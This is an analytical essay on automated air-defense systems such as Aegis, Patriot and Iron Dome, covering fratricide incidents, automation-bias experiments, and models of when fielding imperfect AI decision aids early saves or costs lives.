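Automation has a clearer advantage in speed than in accuracy. A ship's radar can first detect a sea-skimming missile at roughly 20 nautical miles, a distance an Exocet covers in about two minutes. If an officer needs 20 seconds to check each track and approve a shot, he can deal with six missiles in that time. If ten arrive together, the ship won't fire at four of them, however good his judgment is. Adding officers helps only until they start to compete for the same launchers and radar time.

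Iron Dome's record is the best evidence that automation matters in practice. It has repeatedly faced salvos with dozens of rockets in the air at once, each with a flight time of about a minute, and no crew could have calculated the landing points by hand. The software has limits too, and some rockets got through when Hamas fired thousands on the morning of 7 October 2023.

The Red Sea fighting is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. The Navy's 380 engagements over 15 months average less than one a day. The attacks came in bursts, but people still had time to authorize many of the shots, as Hodges did. The ships needed automation to detect threats, track them and guide their own missiles. The missile that came within a mile of the Gravely was one of the few known cases where waiting for a human decision would probably have been fatal.

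A commander can also authorize fire against a whole raid instead of approving each shot. He can set a battery to automatic for ten minutes, in a sector closed to friendly aircraft, and switch it back afterwards. Saturation is therefore a good reason to have an automatic mode and practice using it, but not to leave it on while friendly jets are coming in to land.

Automation does not solve the problem of supply either. Even a ship that shoots down every drone will run out of missiles if the enemy can build drones faster than the Navy can replace the missiles. Clark told Task & Purpose that the Navy used more air-defense missiles in those 15 months than in all the years since the 1991 Gulf War. By mid-2024 it had turned to cheaper weapons against drones.

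### Systems that had decades to improve

Most of these successes came from old systems. By the time Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot were used against Houthi and Russian attacks, their makers had spent about four decades correcting them, often after well-known failures. A newly fielded AI system would not have had those decades of correction, so the Red Sea record is a poor predictor of its first year in combat.

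Aegis is an old system but still has reliability problems. DOT&E's *Aegis Modernization Program* reports that testers ran tracking exercises in March 2025 aboard USS Chosin, a cruiser of the same class as Gettysburg, and found problems with both Aegis and the network through which ships share radar data. DOT&E rated one recent version of Aegis "not currently operationally suitable" because it broke down too often. Its judgment of how well that version would perform in combat is classified, and it had too little data to judge this for most other recent versions.

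The Navy still uses Aegis while testing continues. It received the first destroyer with the newest version in June 2023 and expects to finish the operational tests in fiscal year 2028. In effect, it accepts known defects as a smaller risk than delay, at least for upgrades to a system whose value it knows. The Red Sea record suggests this was reasonable, since keeping Aegis ships at home would have left merchant crews without their best protection. Gettysburg's crew needed to know that their IFF had failed, and telling them would not have delayed any ship.

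Iron Dome is the exception among the old systems and the best case here for moving fast. Danny Gold, the general in charge of Israeli military research, started the program before he had the required approvals, and Israel's state comptroller later criticized him for it. The first battery reached the field about four years after the defense ministry chose the design. The prime minister then described it as still experimental, but it shot down its first rocket within two weeks.

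The conditions were unusually favorable for a new system. Rockets from Gaza look little like friendly aircraft, a mistaken launch usually harmed nobody, and frequent attacks gave the engineers a steady supply of real data. Patriot over Iraq in 2003 and Gettysburg in 2024 had to distinguish a few hostile missiles from many friendly aircraft. A general-purpose AI model that helps choose targets would face a problem much more like theirs, with fewer chances to learn from harmless mistakes.

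## Two services, two ways of using automation: Patriot and Aegis

The Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis do much the same work. Kahn and colleagues, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argue that the Army taught its crews to favor the system's output over their own judgment, while the Navy taught its crews to favor their own judgment. If organizations make that much difference, the speed of fielding may matter less than the erosion claim implies.

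### Rules written before the fight

An Aegis crew controls its automation through "doctrines", rules the crew enters and switches on ahead of time. Kahn and her colleagues compare these with Patriot's modes.

| Task | Aegis | Patriot |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying a track by hand | The crew assigns an identity | The crew assigns an identity |
| Identifying a track automatically | Three doctrines, which the crew can use separately or together | One automatic identification mode |
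| Proposing a shot | Auto SM: the system picks out threats and the crew fires | Semi-automatic mode: the same |
| Firing | Auto-Special: the system fires on threats that meet set conditions unless someone stops it | Automatic mode: the same |

One of the three identification doctrines sends IFF challenges to aircraft within a chosen area. Another labels tracks by their position, speed, course and IFF reply. The third, Drop-Track, removes false tracks, such as those caused by weather. In principle, a crew near a busy airway could let the computer send the challenges, label the tracks manually, and allow automatic fire only at objects that could not be mistaken for an airliner.

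The Navy's specification for combat-system manuals, *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, requires the manuals to cover how crews manually insert doctrine to adjust the system's automated reactions. A reader's published notes on Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* compare Aegis operators to programmers because the operators write and test the doctrines themselves.

Hawley, the Army psychologist who studied the 2003 shootdowns, calls Patriot's automatic mode "mostly an all-or-none operating mode". This is hard to reconcile with the table, which lists the same four levels for Patriot and Aegis. Patriot crews also had some choice, since in 2003 they could use automatic mode for ballistic missiles alone. Hawley's description fits better once the crew has made that choice. The batteries near Karbala had only a crude way to prevent automatic firing, which was to keep their launchers on standby.

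The more important difference may be that Aegis crews write their own rules, while Patriot's programmers wrote the broad criteria for anti-radiation missiles that the British Tornado happened to match. A crew that writes its own rule has a better idea of which targets the rule will include. But Aegis's finer settings could not have prevented the Navy from shooting down the Iranian airliner in 1988 or USS Gettysburg from shooting down an F/A-18 in 2024, because the captain decided to fire in both cases.

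### What the Navy taught its crews

Kahn and her colleagues support their contrast with official guidance. In 2002 the Army told Patriot crews to fight in automatic engagement mode by default. On Aegis ships, several qualified sailors help identify each aircraft, and they can do it by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warned that IFF equipment may malfunction and advised crews to get as many units as possible to check an aircraft that did not reply.

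The manual appeared three years after the Vincennes shootdown, so it cannot show that the crew had learned to doubt their equipment by 1988. Its advice was also flawed. If time was short and no correct reply came, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy." Under this rule, a broken radio counts as evidence of hostility, and Gettysburg's crew made much the same mistake 33 years after the manual appeared.

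### The Navy's research after 1988

After the Vincennes shootdown, Congress funded a research program called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). Its researchers began by watching experienced officers handle simulated air-defense problems with the displays then in use. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996), in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, report that the officers mixed up track numbers, such as 7003 and 7033, and confused climbing aircraft with descending ones. They also held on to their first judgment of a threat when later information contradicted it. The Vincennes crew had probably made all three mistakes. Experienced officers made them again in a simulator, which suggests that the displays were at fault as well as the crew.

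In the mid-1970s, Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, which built Aegis, foresaw part of the problem. He had served in Vietnam on ships with forerunners of Aegis. According to *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software development contributes to military accidents, Jaffe wanted the display to show how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing. He remembers "literally screaming" at his boss about it, but RCA left the indicator out.

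The TADMUS researchers built a prototype that used an arrow to show whether each aircraft was climbing, level or descending, and drew the aircraft's recent path from the side. To counter the habit of sticking to a first judgment, it also listed the evidence for and against the aircraft's current identification and the assumptions behind it. The designers deliberately left the decisions to the officers.

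Morrison and his colleagues tested an earlier version of the prototype on eight expert teams, each centered on a captain and a tactical action officer. Every team worked through four crowded, ambiguous scenarios, two with the prototype beside their usual displays and two without it. The researchers varied the order so that practice would not favor either condition. With the prototype, the teams:

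- needed significantly fewer messages to clarify what was happening;
- identified significantly more of the critical aircraft and ships early in the scenario;
- took significantly more defensive actions against imminent threats.

Observers checked once a minute whether the officers were attending to the prototype, and they were in 66 percent of the checks.

These results are encouraging, but eight teams is a small sample, and the researchers could not separate the contribution of each display. None of the three measures includes shots at the wrong aircraft. Defending against more imminent threats would have helped the crew of the Stark. The prototype would have saved the airliner only if officers changed their minds on seeing an arrow that showed the aircraft climbing, and the three measures do not show whether they would.

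The program also developed training. Johnston, Paris and Smith, in *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, report that the training and the displays had each improved performance in separate experiments. In 1999 they were preparing to test the two together by comparing eight six-person teams that had both with eight that had neither. Teaching all the methods would have taken about twelve and a half hours, so they chose the most useful parts and fitted them into about five and a half. The students were experienced officers with at least 48 hours on the simulator. Useful extra training for such officers may take hours rather than months.

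Shore-based courses were not enough once budgets and crews shrank and ships spent more time overseas. McCarthy, Johnston and Paris describe a self-paced trainer that sailors could use aboard ship, with lessons drawn from the research. The experiments show what better displays and teaching can do in a simulator, but they don't show that the crews of 2024 had either.

### The Army's reforms after 2003

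The Army made its own changes after Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. Hawley thinks the most important change was accepting that the system is not always right. The Army also increased oversight of decisions to fire, added cases like those shootdowns to training, and taught operators to question how the system had classified a track.

The Army also changed the controls. After the shootdowns, some units routinely kept their launchers on standby to prevent automatic firing, although doing so had contributed to the F/A-18 shootdown. Hawley describes the replacement, a setting called Weapon Safe, in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). It has the same effect as standby without its drawbacks, because the operator must explicitly consent to each engagement. The Army added this setting after Patriot had been in service for about two decades.

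Training was harder to change. Hawley's team and the Army's air defense school built a demonstration course around deliberate practice, in which trainees work repeatedly on difficult cases under expert instructors. They tried it with soldiers from an operational unit and got good results. The Army then let units acquire the extra training equipment but did little to adopt the teaching method, which Hawley considered the most important part.

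Patriot units also kept losing the people they had trained. Research suggests that an operator needs several years of full-time work just to become competent, and the Army's normal job rotation rarely allows that long. Meanwhile, the system grew harder to use. After a test around 2010, the Pentagon's testing director, Michael Gilmore, wrote that Patriot needed operator expertise that "exceeds the current Army training standard." Army evaluators had reached the same conclusion about the software that Hawley's team watched in 2006.

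In 2017 Hawley judged that training was still too short. The Army had not substantially lengthened it, and errors like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of new software, particularly when events departed from the script. He gives no error rate, so we cannot tell from his account whether the errors had become rarer. Crews should also make more mistakes in tests that surprise them, and the Defense Science Board had asked for such surprises in training. Still, the Army had been warned about rote drills in 2004, and thirteen years later Hawley, who had studied them most closely, saw only a partial correction.

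### High-reliability organizations

Some organizations run dangerous operations for years with very few accidents. Researchers call them high-reliability organizations, and Hawley's examples are air traffic control centers, nuclear submarines and the flight decks of aircraft carriers. Their members stay wary even when nothing has gone wrong. They look for small errors before they grow, study their failures, and let experienced frontline staff depart from routine when they see a problem.

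Hawley writes that Patriot units did not meet this standard in 2003 and still did not in 2017. His evidence supports this. Crews trusted the system without question and trained by rote, which is the opposite of wariness, and frequent job changes removed the experienced people whose judgment such an organization needs. The Army also missed a chance to learn from the Navy's failure. Hawley found no mention of the Vincennes in two decades of human-factors documents on Patriot, although specialists had discussed the shootdown widely.

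He also says that a force cannot simply decide to become highly reliable. Constant wariness is tiring, and several of the organizations he admires had to build subcultures that clashed with the larger institutions around them.

According to the rival theory, normal accident theory, some accidents are inevitable in systems that have complex interactions between their parts and leave little time to correct a mistake. Hawley accepts this too, and regards shootdowns like Patriot's as normal accidents. The two positions are compatible if good organization makes accidents rarer without eliminating them.

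High-reliability theory has a weakness as a guide to combat. *Machine Failing* points out that many of the military operations its researchers studied, such as aircraft operations outside combat, protected safety from competing goals. An air-defense crew under attack has no such protection, because holding fire can also kill people. The theory also risks circular reasoning if researchers call an organization highly reliable because it has had few accidents, then use that label to explain why it had so few.

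### Does the Navy really do better?

The naval examples people admire are submarines and flight decks, not Aegis cruisers. American crews have made two well-known mistaken shootdowns with each system's missiles. The Navy's Aegis shootdowns killed 290 people, and the Army's Patriot shootdowns killed three. On those figures, the Navy's record is no better than the Army's.

The 36 years between the Navy's two shootdowns are weak evidence for its use of automation, because its ships fired few air-defense missiles between the 1991 Gulf War and the Red Sea fighting and so had few battles in which to make such a mistake. The two missiles Gettysburg fired at friendly jets equal less than 1 percent of the 220 missiles the Navy reported firing in the Red Sea, while Patriot's fratricide share in Iraq was 18 percent. That comparison makes the Navy look better than it should, because its enemy fired far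 more. A fair comparison would need the number of friendly flights near the ships.

The jobs also differ, so some of what looks like a better culture in the Navy may come from having more people and more room. A Patriot battery in 2003 had a small crew in a van, weak communications and tens of thousands of allied sorties overhead, and it might have only seconds to react to a ballistic missile. An Aegis cruiser has a large combat information center and usually more time. The Army came to think that "two people inside a van" could no longer run engagements, and it tested a command post modeled partly on the Navy's.

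The Navy did not apply the lesson of 1988 everywhere, either. In 2017 the destroyer USS John McCain hit an oil tanker, and ten sailors died. The Navy at first blamed the crew, but investigators later found problems with the ship's navigation software. In its own review, the Navy admitted that designers tend to add automation "without considering the effect to operators" trained on older equipment.

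Much of the evidence about Patriot's culture also comes from Hawley. Kahn and her colleagues quote his conclusions, and *Machine Failing* relies on him. Scharre thanks him for his feedback in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), and later wrote the preface to Hawley's 2017 paper. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among separate investigators would be, although the Army's board and the Defense Science Board support Hawley on training.

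The comparison cannot isolate the effect of organization, because it covers only two services and they differ in so many ways. It reasonably supports the narrower conclusion that crews can misuse an automated defense either by trusting it too much, as in 2003, or by misreading a correct display, as in 1988. Kahn and her colleagues agree that neither approach is fail-safe.

### Slow development and slow training

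*Machine Failing* traces the accidents in both services to how contractors developed the software. They used the "waterfall" method, in which the military fixes its requirements at the start and operators try the product near the end, when changes are expensive. This may explain why both the Army and the Navy had accidents, but it can't explain any difference between them, since both used it. Jaffe recalls that the Navy would answer a written specification with "one meeting of a few hours." Congress's auditors also found that Aegis crews in sea tests could work out roughly when a threat would come, from which direction, and what type it would be.

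RCA won the Aegis contract in 1969, and the first cruiser entered service in 1983. Fourteen years was enough time to add an arrow for altitude, so haste was not the problem, but the people who would have asked for the arrow had little say. Letting operators use rough versions early would have been faster and safer. *Machine Failing* cites the Air Force's Kessel Run software, which planners used in the 2021 Kabul evacuation, as evidence that developing in repeated rounds with users can reduce risk. Kessel Run is planning software rather than a weapon, but the example supports the part of Hegseth's program that calls for field experiments with feedback in days.

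ARI argues that brittle automation is a design problem rather than an operator problem, and that fielding a system largely locks in the conditions for human oversight. Weapon Safe is a counterexample, because the Army used it to restore human consent long after fielding. But Weapon Safe was a switch added to fixed rules, and Hawley agrees that deeper faults are hard to remove late.

The erosion claim therefore supports better controls and training more strongly than it supports delay. But the speed of fielding still matters relative to how fast people learn. If an operator needs three years to become competent and a new model arrives every four months, the operator will go through nine models in that time. Some skills carry over, such as asking for a second source before firing, but knowledge of how a particular model fails may not. The Army could not keep Patriot training up to date even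 though the software changed far more slowly. A force that wants frequent updates would have to keep the controls stable and retrain its crews on each model's new faults before letting that model influence a decision to fire.

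## Experiments on people working with imperfect automation

Experimenters can give two groups the same task, let only one use an automated aid, and compare the scores, whereas accident investigators can't rerun an engagement to see what the crew would have done without its equipment. If the people with the aid do worse, the erosion claim is true of that task. In most of the comparisons researchers have pooled, the aid helped even when it made many mistakes, but busy people with a poor aid sometimes did worse than people with none.

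### A flight simulator with a fallible aid

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people flying a simulated aircraft with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft and told them what to do. Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, gives the details in *Automation*, a report to NASA.

Each of the 80 students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target. They also had to press the right button whenever the aircraft passed a point on a map or a gauge entered its red zone, which happened 100 times in a little over an hour. Half of them had an aid that announced these events and told them how to respond. It failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction six times, so it was right 88 percent of the time. The experimenters told these students that the aid could fail but that the gauges and the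 map were always accurate.

| Events | Average correct with the aid | Average correct without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that the aid failed to announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 on which the aid gave a wrong instruction | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The 6.0 in the table follows from the totals, and the other figures come from Skitka. Students with the aid missed 41 percent of the events it failed to announce (errors of omission), while students without it missed 3 percent of the same events. Students with the aid also followed 65 percent of its wrong instructions (errors of commission), even though accurate instruments contradicted them.

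The aid nonetheless raised the total score by five. According to the abstract of the 1999 article, people without the aid outperformed those who had it, but in these figures that is true only for the twelve events on which the aid failed. Part of that gap comes from the scoring, because on the six unannounced events Skitka counted any button press as a success, even a wrong one. This may be why the unaided students did so much better on those events than on ordinary ones.

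The students gained about eleven correct responses from the aid and lost about six. They would have been better off without it if each mistake it caused did more than 1.8 times the harm of an ordinary missed event. An air-defense aid that sped up routine work could easily do more harm than good if it led the crew into a single fratricide.

The students followed the aid even though they underrated it. On average they thought it announced about 81 percent of events, when the true figure was 94 percent. "People like to take short cuts," Skitka explained in Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). The article also describes a more realistic simulation in which nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning, although the experimenters had reminded them of five other signs of fire. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that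 the warning alone would not justify shutting down the engine.

Skitka then tried several remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Adding a second person made no difference to either kind of error, though that person also had arithmetic problems to solve. Ordering students to verify every instruction did not help, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" beside each one. Students who learned about automation bias and the two errors it causes followed fewer wrong instructions (2.6 out of six, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training), but they missed just as many unannounced events. A rule that a human must approve each shot resembles the order to verify, so it may achieve little unless the human also learns how the system tends to mislead people.

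### The 70 percent threshold

A less reliable aid might have hurt the performance of Skitka's students more than it helped. In 2007 Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon tried to find the reliability below which an aid does more harm than good. They collected 35 comparisons from 16 studies and scored each one 1 if the aid significantly improved performance, −1 if it significantly worsened it, and 0 if it did neither. A few cases got 2 or −2. They then fitted a straight line relating these scores to the aid's reliability. The line crossed zero at 70 percent reliability, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 63 to 77 percent.

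Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, redid the analysis for the Federal Aviation Administration. They kept nine of the studies and added three, dropping most of the others because those had not properly compared a particular aid with no aid at all. They also replaced the scores with the effect size *d*, which is the difference between average performance with and without the aid, divided by the standard deviation. By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. If *r* is the reliability of the aid, their line was:

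*d* = 7.11*r* − 4.64

On this line, an aid starts to help at 65 percent reliability. The estimate is close to Wickens and Dixon's, but its confidence interval runs from 39 to 72 percent. Reliability accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in *d*, and aids of similar reliability had very different effects.

| Task | Participants | Reliability of the aid | Effect of the aid (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
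| Searching an artificial display | Unknown | 67% | 2.9 to 3.2 |
| Air traffic control | Certified controllers | 67% | 0.1 |
| Operating a drone | Pilots and students | 64% | −0.8 to −0.4 |
| Flying an aircraft, with an aid prone to misses | Students | 60% | −1.0 to 0.4 |
| Flying an aircraft, with an aid prone to false alarms | Students | 60% | −2.4 to −2.2 |

Every negative result came from one research group's drone and aircraft experiments, shown in the last three rows. Both experiments measured performance on a secondary task while participants were busy with something more important. Rein and colleagues point out that without these two studies there would be no threshold to calculate, because no aid in the other ten did harm. "Roughly 70 percent" therefore summarizes the pooled data fairly, but it is a poor rule for any particular system. The negative results may be more relevant to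 air defense, since crews in combat are often busy too, as the officers aboard the Vincennes were when they tried to identify the airliner while fighting gunboats.

Reliability in these studies also means the share of all calls that were right, including the times the aid correctly gave no warning. If 1,000 friendly aircraft and 10 missiles pass overhead, an aid that never warns is right 99 percent of the time.

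Rein and colleagues met this problem when they assessed Conflict Probe, software that warns air traffic controllers when two aircraft are on course to pass too close to each other. The software scored above 72 percent, the top of their confidence interval, when they counted a large set of correct non-warnings, and below 39 percent, the bottom, when they counted none. Whether it appeared good enough or much too poor therefore depended on how many easy cases they included. A military buyer would learn more from the share of warnings that are right and the share of real threats the aid misses.

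### Too much trust and too little

The students Skitka tested let the aid's errors pass unchecked, as the Patriot crews did in 2003. Unreliable automation can also lower performance in the opposite way, when people bypass it, as Kane and Chaudhry predict. After many false alarms, people respond late to correct warnings or ignore them.

In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005), four groups flew simulated drones under a heavy workload. One group had no aid, one had a perfect aid, and two had aids that were right 60 percent of the time. The researchers recorded where the participants looked. Those whose aid tended to miss problems took their eyes off the ground they were supposed to be watching, and those whose aid tended to give false alerts were slower to look at the system after an alert.

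False alarms seem to hurt performance more than misses do, at least when people are busy. In the aircraft experiment, the two aids were equally reliable, but false alarms lowered performance by more than two standard deviations. Misses lowered it by one standard deviation on one measure and not at all on another. This fits what happened aboard the Stark, where a sailor turned off an alarm because it sounded too often.

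But people keep using a poor aid for longer than the bypass argument assumes. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences* reviews earlier research and reports that people depend on an aid less as it becomes less reliable, but may still depend on it when its reliability is below about 75 percent, even when they would do better to ignore it. People also underuse good aids. When an aid is more reliable than the person using it, the two together do better than the person alone, but worse than if the person always followed the aid. These results suggest that people are more likely to neglect an aid partly than to bypass it outright, although soldiers who live with a bad system for months have more time to lose patience than volunteers in an experiment do.

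### Telling people how good an aid is

Armed forces could try to correct misplaced trust by telling operators how reliable their aid is. A general warning is not enough, since Skitka's students received one and still misplaced their trust. Giving the aid's reliability as a single percentage may not be enough either, as an experiment on combat identification (telling friend from enemy before shooting) illustrates.

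Wang, Jamieson and Hollands ran this experiment with students in 2009. According to the figures in Rein and colleagues, the aid flagged every enemy but also wrongly flagged half of the friends in one condition and a quarter in the other, so it was right 75 and 88 percent of the time. Students performed better with the aid in both conditions (*d* = 0.75 and 1.59), but only the improvement with the more accurate aid was statistically significant.

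Soldiers told only that such an aid was 75 percent reliable would misjudge both of its answers, because it was right 67 percent of the time when it flagged someone as an enemy and always right when it did not. It would be better to tell them never to shoot at anyone the aid has not flagged, and to look for a second sign before shooting at anyone it has flagged.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn tested how people respond to an adviser when it is described in different ways. They surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn described the adviser as either extensively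 tested or still in testing, and chose at random whether the advice was right.

Participants who received advice changed their answer 23 percent of the time. Describing the AI as extensively tested raised the rate by less than two percentage points. Familiarity with AI had a larger effect. Holding other factors constant, the chance of changing an answer after AI advice was about 20 percent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 percent for those with a moderate amount, and 16 percent for those with the most. If soldiers respond in the same way, a short introductory course could make them more likely to defer to AI than no course would.

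About half of the AI's advice was right, so changing an answer to follow it does not by itself show automation bias. A better measure is how often the changes were correct. Among participants who had done badly in practice, about 50 percent of the switches made on AI advice were correct for those who knew least about AI, compared with nearly 70 percent for those who knew most. Knowing more about AI seems to have helped them judge when to follow its advice.

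The 23 percent figure also understates how readily people deferred to the advice. There were only two possible answers and the advice was right half the time, no better than chance, so it would have contradicted a participant's first answer in about half of the rounds. If people switched only when the advice contradicted them, they switched in about 46 percent of disagreements.

Participants had little accuracy to lose by deferring to bad advice. In practice rounds without a time limit, they averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five, compared with the 2.5 expected from guessing. Horowitz and Kahn argue that the public is a reasonable stand-in for the fairly junior personnel who identify aircraft. But trained personnel should do much better than chance, so they would lose more accuracy by deferring to bad advice. They might also defer less, since the participants who did best in practice usually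 changed their answers less often.

Trust may also carry over from one system to the next. Kahn and colleagues cite a study in which drivers who first used a more capable automated driving system kept a baseline of trust in other systems that might be less capable. Operators who receive a new AI model every few months could likewise trust each one because the previous one worked.

### A worked example

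Suppose an operator has to label each track friendly or hostile and is right 75 percent of the time without help. An aid also labels each track, and its mistakes are independent of the operator's. The operator keeps their own answer when the aid agrees, and switches to the aid's answer in some fixed share of the cases where it disagrees.

Let *h* be the operator's accuracy, *a* the aid's accuracy, and *q* the share of disagreements in which the operator defers. The pair is right when both are right, when only the aid is right and the operator defers, or when only the operator is right and does not defer. The pair's accuracy is therefore:

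*ha* + *qa*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *q*)*h*(1 − *a*) = (1 − *q*)*h* + *qa*

The combined accuracy is a weighted average of the operator's and the automation's, so an operator who defers without regard to which is right cannot be more accurate than the better of the two.

| | Aid right 60% of the time | Aid right 80% of the time | Aid right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator alone | 75% | 75% | 75% |
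| Aid alone | 60% | 80% | 95% |
| Together, deferring in 10% of disagreements | 73.5% | 75.5% | 77% |
| Together, deferring in 50% of disagreements | 67.5% | 77.5% | 85% |
| Together, deferring in 90% of disagreements | 61.5% | 79.5% | 93% |
| Together, deferring selectively | 76.5% | 84.5% | 90.5% |

At all three fixed rates of deference, the aid improves accuracy only when it is right more than 75 percent of the time, which is the operator's own accuracy. Too much trust does the most harm when the aid is poor, while operators who trust a good aid too little lose most of its benefit. The 50 percent rate is close to how often Horowitz and Kahn's participants seem to have deferred.

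The break-even point depends on the people as well as the aid, because a skilled crew needs a better aid than a novice crew does. This may be one reason the pooled studies vary so much. Skitka's results fit the formula fairly well. Her students scored 84 without the aid and 89 with it, and the aid was right 88 percent of the time. The formula predicts a score of about 89 for people who almost always defer to such an aid.

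For selective deference, the example assumes that the operator defers in 70 percent of the disagreements where the aid is right, but only 30 percent of those where it is wrong. The operator would need separate evidence to do this, such as an IFF reply or a radio call to a neighboring battery. The aid would then start to improve the operator's accuracy if it was right about 56 percent of the time, and one that was right 60 percent of the time would help slightly. This is a good argument for giving crews a second source of information, but if the aid was right 95 percent of the time, they would still do better to follow it every time.

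An operator who completely ignores a bad aid is right 75 percent of the time, the same as without it. Ignoring the aid therefore wastes the money spent on it but doesn't make the crew less accurate, unless the crew gave up other equipment or people to get it.

The result changes if attending to the aid lowers the operator's own accuracy, say, from 75 to 70 percent. An operator who defers to the aid in half of all disagreements then needs one that is right 80 percent of the time to get back to 75 percent. An operator who defers in only 10 percent of disagreements can't get back to 75 percent, because even a perfect aid would bring the pair to only 73 percent. Distrust and distraction together can produce the loss that the erosion claim predicts, and the simulated drone flights suggest that poor aids distract people.

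The example treats all errors as equally harmful. In air defense, the break-even point would also depend on how much harm each kind of error does and on the mix of traffic. The best firing threshold depends on both of these too.

### From volunteers to military crews

Most participants in these experiments were students or other volunteers, who risked little by being wrong. The few results for trained people are mixed. The certified controllers gained almost nothing from an aid that was right 67 percent of the time but clearly benefited from one that was right 75 percent of the time. Pilots were among the participants whose performance fell with an aid that was right 64 percent of the time, and pilots shut down engines that were not on fire. Training evidently doesn't remove these effects, though there is too little evidence to say how much it reduces them.

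Recent research is closer to the systems now at issue. *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust* (Scielzo and Lin, 2025) studies people controlling collaborative combat aircraft, the drones that air forces want to fly alongside crewed fighters. *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors* (2026) studies false alarms and misses in a simulated task of keeping drones from colliding. In *Bias in the Loop*, 2,784 people checked figures that an AI had extracted from companies' emissions reports, accepting each one or flagging it as wrong. An officer who reviews a list of AI-suggested targets does a similar job with far more at stake.

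The older aids mostly gave brief warnings or instructions. A language model can also give a paragraph of reasons for its recommendation, which might help an officer notice a mistake or make the mistake more convincing. Experiments with gauges and alarms can't show which effect is stronger.

The failures were also much more frequent than a crew would normally see. Skitka's aid made twelve mistakes in a little over an hour, whereas a Patriot crew may go for months without seeing a serious one. People who see frequent mistakes have good reason to keep checking, so short experiments probably underestimate how much a crew will come to trust a system that rarely fails. The low stakes may bias the results the other way, since people who know a mistake could kill someone may check more carefully if they have the time.

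## Models of when early fielding pays

An experiment can show that an imperfect aid helps its users, but not whether a military should field it this year or wait for a better version. That choice depends on how much fighting takes place in the meantime and how much harm the aid's faults do.

### A break-even condition

Suppose a force can field a system now or wait until a fixed later date for a version with fewer faults. Fielding it now pays if:

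*uB* > *L* + *wC*

- *B* is the loss the system would prevent before the later date if operators used it at every opportunity.
- *u* is the share of those opportunities in which they actually use it.
- *L* is the loss its errors cause in the same period, at that level of use.
- *w* is the probability that someone withdraws the system because of its errors.
- *C* is the loss that follows from a withdrawal.

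*C* should include only the protection lost after the later date, when the slower force would have had its better version. The Air Force's restrictions on Patriot, still in place 14 years after the shootdowns, are a loss of this kind. Losing the early version before the later date only reduces *B*, because a force that waits has no system then either, and counting that loss in *C* would overstate *C*.

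The erosion claim overstates the damage from low use. If operators ignore the system in a random half of cases, it prevents half as much harm and makes about half as many mistakes. But a gain can become a loss if operators bypass the useful functions while the errors continue.

The two illustrative cases below use invented numbers. In both, an air defense system stops half of the missiles that would otherwise hit, and its crews use it at 80 percent of opportunities. At that level of use, it shoots down one friendly flight in 20,000. Two people die for each missile that gets through and each friendly flight shot down. A better version arrives after twelve months and stops 80 percent of missiles. If commanders withdraw the early version, they refuse to use the better one for its first six months.

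| | Frequent attacks | Rare attacks, heavy friendly traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles in twelve months | 240 | 6 |
| Friendly flights in twelve months | 12,000 | 240,000 |
| *B*: lives saved with full use | 240 | 6 |
| *uB*: lives saved with actual use | 192 | 4.8 |
| *L*: lives lost to wrongful shots | 1.2 | 24 |
| *w*: chance of withdrawal | 10% | 50% |
| *C*: lives lost through withdrawal | 192 | 4.8 |
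| Net lives saved by fielding early | 171.6 | −21.6 |

A force under frequent attack should field the system at once and hardly needs to know the error rate, because early fielding would still save about 160 lives with ten times as many wrongful shots. Where attacks are rare and friendly traffic is heavy, early fielding causes more deaths than it prevents, and it would only break even if the system made a tenth as many errors.

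The second case reaches 24 deaths only if commanders tolerate twelve shootdowns, which is unlikely. If they withdrew the system after the second shootdown, about two months in, the net loss would fall from about 22 lives to 8. Withdrawal is a loss in the formula, but it also prevents further errors.

Leaving withdrawal aside, this system is worth fielding early if there is more than one missile for every 8,000 friendly flights. Iraq in 2003 had about one for every 4,600, so a system like this would have been worth having there, though not by a wide margin. A longer delay adds missiles and friendly flights in the same proportion, so it changes how many lives are at stake but not the ratio.

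### What use teaches

The calculation uses a fixed error rate, but using a system early can help engineers lower it. Hawley writes that the first users of an automated system must expect a "debugging and calibration period" in which they find out what it can and can't do. They often have to work out how to use it themselves, because the developers did not foresee the problems it would create. Human factors specialists can predict the kinds of errors people will make with a system, but not when or how often. They give designers better advice once a prototype exists.

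Some lessons come only from long use. The enemy adapts to a system only after meeting it, and crews become complacent only after it has worked well for months. A test lasting a few weeks can't reproduce either. Finding rare defects also takes many encounters. If a defect appears once in 1,000 encounters, a trial of 100 encounters has about a 10 percent chance of revealing it, while 3,000 encounters in service have a 95 percent chance.

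But early use supports fielding fast only if people notice, report and fix the errors. Suppose crews notice half of the defects that appear and report half of those, and engineers fix half of the reported ones. Service use then removes only about 12 percent of the defects that appear. A short trial in which testers notice and fix every defect that appears removes almost as many, and it avoids an average of three failures in service per defect.

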